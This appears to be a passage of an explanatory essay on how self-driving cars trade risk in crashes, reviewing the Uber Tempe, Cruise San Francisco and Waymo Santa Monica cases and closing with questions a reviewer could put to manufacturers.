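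A crash in Mountain View, California, in October 2018 provides better evidence about choosing. A car began moving into the lane of a Waymo test van, and the van's human driver took over, steered right and hit a passing motorcyclist. The swerve moved the danger from the people in the two vehicles to someone who was not involved. Waymo said its software would have slowed and shifted slightly within the lane instead. This supports part of Twohig's case, since a computer that monitors every direction at once has options that a startled person doesn't.

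Braking can move risk too, usually onto whoever is behind. On the San Francisco Bay Bridge in November 2022, a Tesla with its driver-assistance software in use changed lanes and slowed sharply for no apparent reason, protecting nobody and causing an eight-car pile-up that injured nine people. In Atlanta in October 2026, a Waymo stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way, and the truck's trailer scraped along its side as the truck turned. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries (The Machine Record). Stopping left the passenger within reach of the trailer, but driving on might have been worse, so this is a weak example of braking moving risk. Hard braking doesn't seem to have caused many extra rear-end crashes across Waymo's fleet. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven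 cars.

Nobody has counted how often cars face a real choice between victims, because crash reports don't record what else the car could have done. Waymo's cars have had about one crash with serious injuries per 90 million miles. If one in a hundred of these crashes involved a choice between victims, there would be roughly one such choice every 9 billion miles, which is too rare for any passenger to worry about. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if cars like Waymo's did all of that driving, they would face about 350 of these choices a year. The true share could be far from one in a hundred, and some choices end without serious injury and never reach the records.

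Twohig is probably right that these choices are very rare for any one car, and that careful driving is the best way to keep them rare. He is wrong if he means that manufacturers don't need to decide what the car should do.

### Tempe, 2018: a bad trade

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator meant to supervise it was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board published a detailed account the following year.

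The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed its response for a full second.

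Uber had built in this one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car brakes hard for a danger that isn't there. It meant the delay to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't sound a warning until the delay was over.

Another design choice made this worse. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. A planner that minimises expected harm would have braked hard, because a pedestrian's injuries depend largely on the speed of the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began and hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² over the roughly 22 metres between those points would have cut its speed to under 20 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

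False alarms endanger people, as the Bay Bridge pile-up showed, so Uber had good reason to try to reduce them. But it did so by delaying emergency braking by a second and relying on a bored human operator to compensate. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

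The Board found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber later removed the delay. A reviewer with access to the design documents could have found it beforehand, and a single test with someone crossing mid-block would probably have exposed it.

### San Francisco, 2023: a sensible rule in the wrong situation

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at over 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

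The car was following a rule to pull over after certain collisions. This rule normally protects people, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was under the car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these steps from the car's data.

Here the software failed to detect that moving the car put anybody at risk. The designers had not undervalued the pedestrian, and changing the weights would not have helped. A hard rule against moving after hitting a pedestrian would not have helped either, because the software didn't detect that the car had hit one from the front. The rule has to cover uncertainty, so that after any collision the car stays where it is unless it can establish that nobody is under it or against it. Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars and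 changed the software so that they would remain stationary after similar crashes. The drawback is that more cars will block the road after minor bumps.

The case also shows the risk of relying on operators' reports. Cruise's initial report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, which video from the car showed. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence the investigation.

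A rule that works for one car can also fail when a whole fleet follows it. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a blackout in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, so cars stopped and clustered at dark junctions. None crashed and nobody was hurt. But a stopped robotaxi could delay an ambulance, and crash statistics would not include a patient who died waiting for the ambulance.

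### Santa Monica, 2026: braking in lane

Defant's list of failures includes a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car during the morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

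If those figures are right, the car did well, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The car also avoided Uber's mistake by braking hard even though it could no longer prevent the collision. But the model assumes that a human driver would have approached at the same speed. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have been doing 10 mph, and could perhaps have stopped. The most important choice may therefore have been the speed the planner set several seconds before the emergency, which was a trade-off between travel time and the risk to a child the car couldn't yet detect. The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

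### Questions for a manufacturer

A reviewer could reasonably ask for written answers to these questions, with the test results behind them:

1. When the car can no longer avoid a collision, does it still brake as hard as it can? What could delay the braking, and by how long?
2. How many false alarms did the company accept in exchange for earlier braking, and who approved that figure?
3. Which manoeuvres does the software rule out completely? What does it do when every available path breaks a rule?
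4. In repeated simulations of the same emergency, at what point does the car switch from endangering one person to endangering another? Does the answer change with the number of people, or with their apparent age or sex?
5. How does the car establish that nobody is underneath it before it moves off after a collision?
6. How does it choose its speed near places where a person could be hidden from its sensors?
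7. Does it save the paths it rejected, and can investigators get that record without the company's permission?
8. How many people has the fleet injured, broken down into its own passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians? Do the figures include crashes that the car may have caused without touching anyone?
9. If the planner is a learned one, which of these tests did the company repeat after the latest update, and did an outsider choose any of the scenes?
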